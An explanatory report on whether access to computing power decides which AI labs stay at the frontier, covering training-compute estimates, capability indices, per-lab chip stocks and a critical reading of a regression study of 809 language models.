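# Does access to computing power determine which AI labs stay at the frontier?

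## What do "compute access" and "the frontier" mean, and how are they measured?

AI labs are companies that build large AI models, the programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, software agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are among the best known. Labs train and run their models on specialised chips, many from the American company Nvidia, and some labs can use far more of these chips than others.

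Compute is the computing power a lab can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given date. Many people in the industry and in AI policy believe that compute determines which labs stay at the frontier. Testing that belief requires measuring both compute and capability, and defining "determines" carefully.

### Counting the arithmetic in one training run

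Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models a simple approximation works well:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more operations. If a model sends each token through only a fraction of its parameters, *N* includes only that fraction.

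For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs have used for training, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common for this work. No lab reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. At 30%, the run would take about 23 days.

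Labs rarely publish *N* and *D* for their best models, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware instead, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI models and hardware, used this breakdown to explain the growth in training compute. For the largest models since 2018, training compute rose about 4.2-fold a year, while the number of chips in a run rose about 1.7-fold, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of the hardware 1.4-fold. Utilisation, which Epoch could estimate for only 22 models, barely changed. More chips therefore account for roughly 40% of the growth, the largest share of any factor. At this pace, a lab that matches the largest run one year and repeats it the next will use about a quarter of the leaders' compute.

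### One run, or the whole stock

"Compute access" can mean either the size of a single training run or the total stock of chips a lab can use. The formula above measures the size of a run, and some laws impose duties on developers whose runs exceed a size threshold. A single run may use only a small share of a lab's chips. A lab with 100,000 H100s could finish the invented run in under two days using all of them, but it would more likely use 10,000 for 17 days and leave the other 90,000 for other work.

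Labs use compute for final training runs, experiments and inference. Final training runs produce the models that a lab releases. Experiments include trying out ideas, making synthetic data and training models that are never released. Inference means running trained models, for customers or for the lab's own staff. All three draw on one stock of chips, so a lab with a very popular product can be short of chips for research even if it has more chips than its rivals. Two labs can also release models trained with the same amount of compute, even though one had enough compute for ten times as many failed attempts beforehand. The discussion of algorithms covers how labs split their chips, since better algorithms come from experiments.

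Stocks contain different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. If a newer chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, then 20,000 of them count as 50,000 H100-equivalents. The unit allows a rough comparison between Google's own chips and Nvidia's. But it counts only peak speed, and how much of that speed a lab can use depends on memory and the connections between chips. The ratio between two chips can also change with the number format. A figure in H100-equivalents is best read as an upper limit on what a stock can do, and for most labs it is an outsider's estimate.

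### Why anyone expects more compute to help

The expectation rests largely on scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind, trained series of models of increasing size and measured each model's error in predicting text it had not seen. As parameters, data and compute grew, the error fell smoothly, following a power law closely enough that labs could forecast the result of a large run from small ones. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a roughly equal gain, so the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP helps about as much as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ did, but requires ten times as much additional compute. A lab with twice its rival's training compute should therefore expect only about 30% of the gain that a tenfold advantage would bring. The laws hold for a fixed training method and predict only error on text, so a separate measure of capability is needed to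 tell whether a lower error makes a model better at useful work.

### Putting models on one scale

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Developers also usually tested their 2023 and 2026 models on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works around both problems by giving every model one number for its capability, and every benchmark one number for its difficulty and a slope for how fast scores on it rise as models improve. Epoch AI likens the index to chess ratings, which are based on a player's results against opponents of known strength.

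Epoch AI's *Methodology* ties the three together with the formula that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

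Epoch estimates all of these numbers together from the table of scores, using the tests that models have in common. Suppose one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C. Epoch can use their scores on B, together with the results of every other model that took two of the three tests, to estimate how hard A is relative to C and place both models on one scale. It then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, scores 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other. According to Epoch's guide to the index, a 10-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

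The ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, without any assumption about how capability relates to compute, release date or the organisation behind a model. So if models with more training compute have higher ECI scores, that result was not built into the index.

Different benchmarks tend to rank AI models in a similar order, which is decent support for measuring capability on a single scale. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, it was still 0.68. But Epoch notes that models released years apart rank the same way on nearly any test, which raises the correlations. Rivals at the frontier are usually only months apart, so their ranking can vary more from one benchmark to another.

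The ECI has other weaknesses as a way to compare labs. Developers can tune models to do well on known benchmarks, and the makers of open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) seem to do so more aggressively, so the ECI may overstate how capable their models are. Google DeepMind, which the index ranks, paid for the research paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers worked on the paper, although Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product. Scores also shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index with new data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in an earlier Epoch AI table, but trailed it by 153.1 to 153.3 in the September 2026 table. These changes are well within the scores' 90% intervals, which are commonly two or three points either way for recent leaders.

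The other widely quoted measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is built more simply. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a set of evaluations under standard conditions and takes a weighted average of the scores. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company chooses the tests and weights itself and replaces tests as models master them.

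Each new version of the index changes what a point means. VentureBeat reported that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 arrived in January 2026, though the models had not become any worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in a 6 August update (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but a month later it scored 51 on version 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 in Artificial Analysis's listing under the categories of version 5. No fixed correction converts scores between versions, because each model's gain or loss depends on which tests were added or removed. The index is therefore sound for comparing two labs within a single version, but not for drawing a trend across versions.

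### From points to months

A gap in points means little to most readers, so analysts often convert it into a lag, the number of months between when the frontier reaches a capability level and when a given lab does. A quick way to estimate the lag is to divide the gap by the rate at which the frontier score is rising. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A lab that is 7.5 points behind would be about six months behind at the later rate and about eleven months behind at the earlier one, so the estimate depends on which period the rate comes from.

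The more direct way to measure the lag is to look up dates, and it can give a different answer. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and has an ECI of 151.0 in Epoch AI's September table. The leader at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, has 158.6, so the gap was about 7.5 points, or six months by division. But Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass 151, on 18 November 2025, only five months before Kimi K2.6. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7. That widened the gap to 10.7 points, or more than eight months by division, while the lag by dates was still five months.

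Averages show the same discrepancy. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models of 2026 an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, but at 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months. The frontier advances in jumps, which the two methods treat differently. Comparing dates comes closer to what "lag" means, and dividing the score gap by the yearly gain is the fallback when only scores are available. With either method, an error of two or three points in a score equals about two months of progress, so a lag of a month or two between labs is hard to tell from none. Both methods also count only released models, and a lab may have had a model working internally for some time before releasing it.

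### Why training compute describes a model less well than it did

Until 2024, plotting models' capability against their training compute was fairly straightforward, because most of that compute went into pre-training, the first stage of building a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, and 6*ND* counts the arithmetic this takes. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a usable assistant, for example by training it further on good answers. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

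In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Labs train such models with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that between that month and September 2026 the frontier rose by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. Much else changed in those years, including chip stocks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Comparing two DeepSeek models comes closer. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained base as its V3 model and released it less than a month later. V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7, a difference that pre-training alone does not explain.

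An estimate of training compute can in principle include reinforcement learning, though labs seldom say how much of it they did. Compute used to answer a query is harder to account for, because the user can turn it up or down. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 57 on its highest reasoning setting and 43 on its lowest. That gap is wider than the gap between many rival models, even though the model's training compute is the same at every setting. Reinforcement learning and long answers both use a lab's chips, but the pre-training figure includes neither, which is a reason to look at the lab's whole stock of chips as well as its largest training run.

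### What "determines" could mean

The claim that compute determines which labs stay at the frontier could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

"Determine" could mean that compute is necessary, so that no lab reaches the frontier or stays there without a great deal of it. A single lab that did so with little compute would refute this claim. Whether a lab counts as a counterexample depends on how far behind it can be and still be "at" the frontier. A lab with little compute whose model lags by four months would be a counterexample only if the definition allows a lag that long. The amount of compute that counts as "a great deal" also keeps rising, roughly fourfold a year for the largest training runs.

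Or it could mean that compute is sufficient, so that a lab with enough chips will reach the frontier whatever its other failings. Labs that had the chips and fell behind are evidence against this. Compute could be necessary without being sufficient, and evidence that every leading lab has a lot of chips supports only the claim that it is necessary.

The strongest version of the claim is that compute determines the ranking even among labs that already have a lot of it, so the lab with the most chips has the best model. Scaling laws give this version limited support. The labs with the most compute may differ from one another by a factor of two or three. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain, that difference is worth less than half of one such gain, and a modest advantage in method could cancel it. Later sections test each of the three claims, beginning with whether the labs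 with the most chips have the best models.

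## Do the labs with the most chips have the best models?

At the end of 2025, the labs with more chips mostly had the better models, with Meta as the clear exception. That pattern had almost disappeared by September 2026 and had partly returned by November. The rankings of labs by compute and by model quality are both uncertain, the compute ranking more so.

### How many chips each lab could use

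Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave tentative estimates in May of the chips that five labs, probably those with the most compute in the world, were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) revised these estimates in September. Both include rented chips, which make up nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The evidence is much better for some labs than for others, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains.

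OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many chips that could run, based on which Nvidia chips OpenAI was probably adding each year and how much power each one draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same answer. The main uncertainty is what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. If it includes cooling and other overheads, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute than estimated. But it probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could add about 25%.

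The figure for xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) has the narrowest range, because most of its chips are in two data centres in Memphis and the company has said how many there are. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which its rival OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests it had less than that, but Anthropic uses many cheaper chips made by Amazon and Google and may have added much of its capacity late in the year. One Amazon campus in Indiana accounts for about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

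It is fairly clear how many chips Google and Meta own, but not what share their AI labs get. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 4 million were installed. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI used this figure and some guesswork to estimate Google DeepMind's share of the total at 46%, with a range from a third to two thirds. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and used many of them for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's total, with a self-described "vibe-sy" range of 33% to 80%.

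### The models beside the chips

The table below compares these estimates with the scores of each lab's best model at two dates. The scores for the end of 2025 come from one edition of Epoch AI's ECI, and those for November 2026 come from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the scores of the models ranked below it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60 until Fable 5.2 overtook it, so Meta and xAI can have scored at most 60.

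| Lab | Compute, May 2026 estimate (H100-equivalents) | Compute, September 2026 estimate (90% interval) | Best model, end of 2025 (ECI) | Best model, mid-November 2026 (Artificial Analysis index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.2, 152.0 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 |
| Google DeepMind | probably under half of Google's 4–5 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 |
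| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.9 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| Meta | part of Meta's 2.3 million | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Llama 4 Maverick, 132.7 | 60 or less |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4, 147.4 | 60 or less |

The compute column shows end-of-2025 stocks even for the 2026 models, because Epoch AI has made no formal estimate for the end of 2026. Those stocks have changed since. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute to $50 billion, and Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as it spent in all of 2025. Some of Anthropic's rise to first place may therefore reflect chips that the table does not count.

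### What a correlation over five labs can tell

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they have nothing to do with each other:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a lab's rank in compute and its rank in model quality, and *n* is the number of labs. With five labs the formula becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/20.

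The September median estimates rank the labs by compute as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI. The ECI ranking at the end of 2025 is DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta. Anthropic is third in both and every other lab is one place off, so the Spearman rank correlation is 0.8. But if the errors in the compute estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are independent and roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply about a 40% chance that DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. In that case, only Meta and xAI would be out of place, and the correlation would be 0.9.

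Other swaps change the correlation more. By the same reasoning, Meta had roughly a 30% chance of having more compute than Anthropic, and swapping those two, with OpenAI still first, lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.6. One could also argue for counting the chips each lab had a year earlier, since labs need time to turn chips into models. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 put DeepMind first with 420,000 H100-equivalents, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, and xAI, which was last with 203,000. This order gives a correlation of 0.7.

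The date of the model ranking makes a bigger difference than any of this. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on Artificial Analysis (2026)'s index, with Meta third and xAI fourth. Google came seventh, behind the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.AI as well. The correlations for the three dates, with the compute figures unchanged, are:

| Model ranking | OpenAI first in compute | DeepMind first in compute |
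|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, ECI | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Early September 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.1 to 0 |
| Mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis index | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The September ranges cover both possible orders of Anthropic and OpenAI, which tied three days later, and the November ranges cover both possible orders of Meta and xAI. Most of the movement comes from Google, which fell from first among the five labs to last and then rose to third.

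The same models can also rank differently on another index. In January 2026, the Artificial Analysis index scored GPT-5.2 at 50, Claude Opus 4.5 at 49 and Gemini 3 Pro at 48, as The Decoder reported, which put the ECI's leader third. Arena, where people vote between models without knowing which is which, gives a different order again. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places there in the week of 16–22 November 2026, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the fifth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Arena measures what users prefer, which is not quite the same as capability.

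Five labs are too few to settle the question, even if every rank were certain. There are 120 ways to order five labs, and 8 of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more with any fixed order, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in fifteen. The comparison also includes only labs with many chips. Each had more than half a million H100-equivalents, and the largest stock was less than three times the smallest, so labs with a tenth as much compute are left out. The next section describes a study that avoids both problems by comparing hundreds of models of very different sizes.

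### Companies with plenty of chips and weaker models

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If owning chips were sufficient, Microsoft and Amazon would both have models near the top. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged their efforts to build large models of their own less mature than Google's or Meta's. Microsoft's best entry in the ECI table for the end of 2025 is Phi-4, from December 2024, with 130.8. OpenAI's o1 came out the same month and has 142.3. (Microsoft made Phi-4 small on purpose, so the gap exaggerates the difference in skill.)

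Microsoft and Amazon are weak evidence against the claim that compute is sufficient, because neither can use all of its chips for its own models. Epoch AI notes in its work on chip ownership that Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute and Amazon is one of Anthropic's. Many of their chips are used for other companies' models, including two of the best. How many are left for their own researchers is not public.

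Google is a better test because it probably owns more AI compute than any other company, and even the low end of the range for DeepMind is well above xAI's total. Yet it spent part of 2026 far behind. In late October its best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50 on the new version 5 of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Three weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Opus 5.5's score moved by only one point in that time, so changes to the index explain almost none of Google's gain. A sudden increase in Google's chips is not a plausible explanation either, since the chips that trained Carbon must have been running for some time before its release.

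A very large stock of chips did not keep Google at the frontier throughout the year, although it may have helped Google return. Google does not seem to have thought it had chips to spare, since Epoch AI records a deal for it to rent 110,000 from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Meta is a clearer example, as it ended 2025 nearly 15 ECI points behind xAI, which probably had less compute. A later section discusses why.

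### Has a lab with few chips ever led?

No lab with few chips is known to have led the ECI. Of the labs in the table for the end of 2025, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released models that set a record after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Meta and xAI did not, despite having many chips. The lead went back and forth in 2026, and in June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. Chinese labs have never held the lead. Epoch AI found that their models trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

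The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. No compute-poor lab took the lead in that time, though one would expect at least one to have done so, even briefly, if clever methods alone were enough. Anthropic comes closest to being an exception. It had only about half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, but that was still around 200,000 H100-equivalents.

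This is decent evidence that a lab needs a lot of compute to lead, though a lab with a leading model also finds it easier to raise money for chips. Staying close to the leaders seems to require less compute. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index (2026), and in September Moonshot and Z.AI both ranked above Google. Epoch AI's explorer does not yet include Chinese labs, so there is no comparable estimate of their chips, but Epoch believes that the five American labs had the most.

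Some of that closeness may have come from the tests. Evaluations with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for, make up 60% of the weight in version 5 of the index. When Artificial Analysis introduced that version, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The new version also changed the subjects tested, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point increase came from the added secrecy.

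### The biggest training run and the best model

In the best-known comparison of single training runs, the better-scoring model probably used less compute. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute, because OpenAI got more improvement per dollar from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0, compared with 137.2 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, has 139.8, though its interval overlaps with that of GPT-4.5.

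OpenAI's stock of chips grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half for research and training and half to serve customers. In 2024, most of its research and training compute had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab can therefore make its final run smaller and still need a growing stock of chips for the experiments that determine what goes into that run. GPT-5 is evidence against ranking models by the size of their final runs, but much weaker evidence against ranking labs by their chips.

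The same comparison is not possible for the leading models of 2026 because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the training compute of their closed models. Epoch AI describes its data on such models as limited from early 2025 on. Only the two companies could establish whether Claude Fable 5.2 used more training compute than GPT-6.2 Astra, which it beats by three points.

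## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models and found that training compute explains about a third of the differences in their test scores. This is a different measure from the paper's headline figure, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

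The three researchers collected models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard of open-weight models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, using outside estimates of both numbers for the large closed models. They left out 10 reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. The study covers 809 models but far fewer separate training runs, because many of the models are variants of one another. The 770 leaderboard entries derive from 211 base models.

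### The regression

Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to the data:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{residual}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score *y*. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2, so the same increase in log-odds adds fewer percentage points as a model nears a perfect score. On the right, β₀ is a constant, *c* is training compute, and β_c is the rise in log-odds when compute grows tenfold.

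The period term measures progress that the whole field shared, such as published algorithms. It compares models from two periods, October 2023 to June 2024 and July 2024 to March 2025, with those from the year before. The developer term measures the advantage of a lab's models over those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. This advantage is the "secret sauce" of the title, and it could come from better data, training methods or engineering. The residual is what remains unexplained for each model.

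Across all 809 models, β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by *e*^0.789, or 2.2. That raises a score of 50% to about 69% and a score of 90% to about 95%. The standard error is 0.192, so the gain from 50% could plausibly be between 10 and 26 percentage points.

### Expressing efficiency as compute

Dividing any other effect by 0.789 shows how many tenfold increases in compute would have raised scores by the same amount. The equivalent multiple of compute is:

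$$M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/0.789}$$

The effect of shared progress between the first period and the last is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as in late 2024 to reach the same score with the same kind of model. The table also applies the formula to several developers.

| Effect | Log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute |
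|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10× |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60× |

The efficiency estimates for the leading frontier labs are too imprecise to use. Even if the 0.789 is exactly right, OpenAI's 95% interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency. DeepSeek's runs from 0.6 to 8 times. For each of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the data are compatible with no efficiency advantage.

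Microsoft's factor of 60 is a much more precise estimate, but it describes small models. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and *c* excludes the compute used to produce that text. Mertens and colleagues also found weak signs that developers of smaller models are more efficient, although the relationship was not statistically significant. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft could have trained a model like GPT-4.5 with a sixtieth of the compute.

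### Shares of the variance

Large labs tend to use more compute and to have better methods, so their high scores could be due to either. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributes. This method adds compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order, records how much each one improves the fit, and averages each one's improvement across the orders.

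By this measure, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all models. Period and developer together explain another 21%, and model-specific residuals account for the remaining 47%. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% and residuals account for 36%. Across all the samples tested, developer effects account for 14% to 34% of the variation, and residuals for 32% to 47%. Dividing time differently or replacing the log-odds with other curves barely changed these shares.

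The share of variance a factor explains depends on which models are compared. The 34% for developer effects comes from splitting the major developers' models into a larger and a smaller half by training compute. Each half covers a narrower range of compute, so compute explains less of the variance and the developers' share goes up. The same would happen in a comparison of a few rivals with similar compute budgets.

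Even within one lab, models with the same training compute differ surprisingly widely in performance. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into MMLU-Pro scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period. That is a gap of about 1.3 in log-odds, so if two models from the same lab had the same training compute and the weaker one scored 50%, the stronger would score about 78%. Some of this gap comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for code may do poorly on an academic exam. Errors in the compute estimates also add to the measured spread, so the true spread is probably smaller than 41-fold, by an unknown amount.

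### What the 80–90% measures

According to the paper's abstract, compute explains 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier. The calculation behind that figure does not compare leading labs, but a reader could easily take it to describe the differences between them. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, could give the same impression, because it attributes the same share of performance to "scale alone".

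Mertens and colleagues added up the regression terms for the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

A fraction like this depends on the baseline amount of compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation can perform in about 40 minutes. Compute explains nearly all of the difference between GPT-4.5 and a model that small. With a baseline of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to what a serious competitor would have used, the same coefficients give 55%. For a rival that used exactly as much compute as GPT-4.5, the share would be zero.

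The paper's other calculation avoids this problem by breaking down the change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, which contributes 2.9 (3.7 tenfold increases at 0.789 each). Shared progress contributes 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3. The model-specific residuals subtract 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's other models would suggest for that much compute. The contribution from compute is therefore larger than the whole improvement, provided that 10^27.6 is right and that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds as much for the largest models as for the rest.

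### Two doubts about the largest models

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study's figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP derives from LifeArchitect's *Models Table*, which lists the model at 5.4 trillion parameters. This figure is eight times Epoch AI's largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

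Extra compute also seems to help larger models less. Among all the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.885 to the log-odds. In the half with more compute, it adds only 0.467, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 61%. Errors in the compute data may make 0.467 too low, especially if compute is overestimated for the biggest models. But the half with more compute is the more relevant sample for a question about the frontier.

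The next table shows how much of the 2.5 log-odds between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 compute accounts for under different assumptions.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | At 0.789 per tenfold increase | At 0.467 per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (the study's figure) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7 | 1.0 |

If training compute was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the study's main coefficient implies that compute accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement. GPT-4.5 then no longer looks disappointing by OpenAI's standards, as the model-specific loss shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.6. With the lower coefficient, compute accounts for about half. In the regression for the larger half, shared progress contributes 0.8 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta contributes 0.7, together slightly more than compute. Compute therefore probably, though not certainly, drove most of the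 frontier's growth up to early 2025.

Because they knew the outside estimates were unreliable, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes 1.5 log-odds to the improvement since Llama 2. The paper again gives the total improvement as 2.5, but the two models' scores imply 1.8. Compute would still account for most of the improvement with either total, which the researchers took as confirmation of their first result.

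However, this check uses the paper's estimate of 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which matches 6*ND* only if *N* includes all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of them for each token, and counting only those gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about an eighteenth as much. Compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds if the coefficient stayed the same, though it might not, since correcting other models of this type would also change the regression. The corrected figure suggests that one of the best models of the period owed its performance mostly to factors other than training compute, so the check does not confirm the main result.

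A second check, on hard mathematics problems called MATH Level 5, gave results closer to the original ones. The share of the top model's score attributed to compute was 75% at the start and 73% at the end. Efficiency varied even more between models than on MMLU-Pro, with a 186-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

### Growth over time and rank on a single date

Compute can explain most of the frontier's rise over two years without explaining which lab is ahead in a given month, just as age explains most of the difference in height among all the children in a school but very little within one class. The top model's training compute grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands during the study, while the chip stocks of the five labs compared earlier differed by a factor of less than three.

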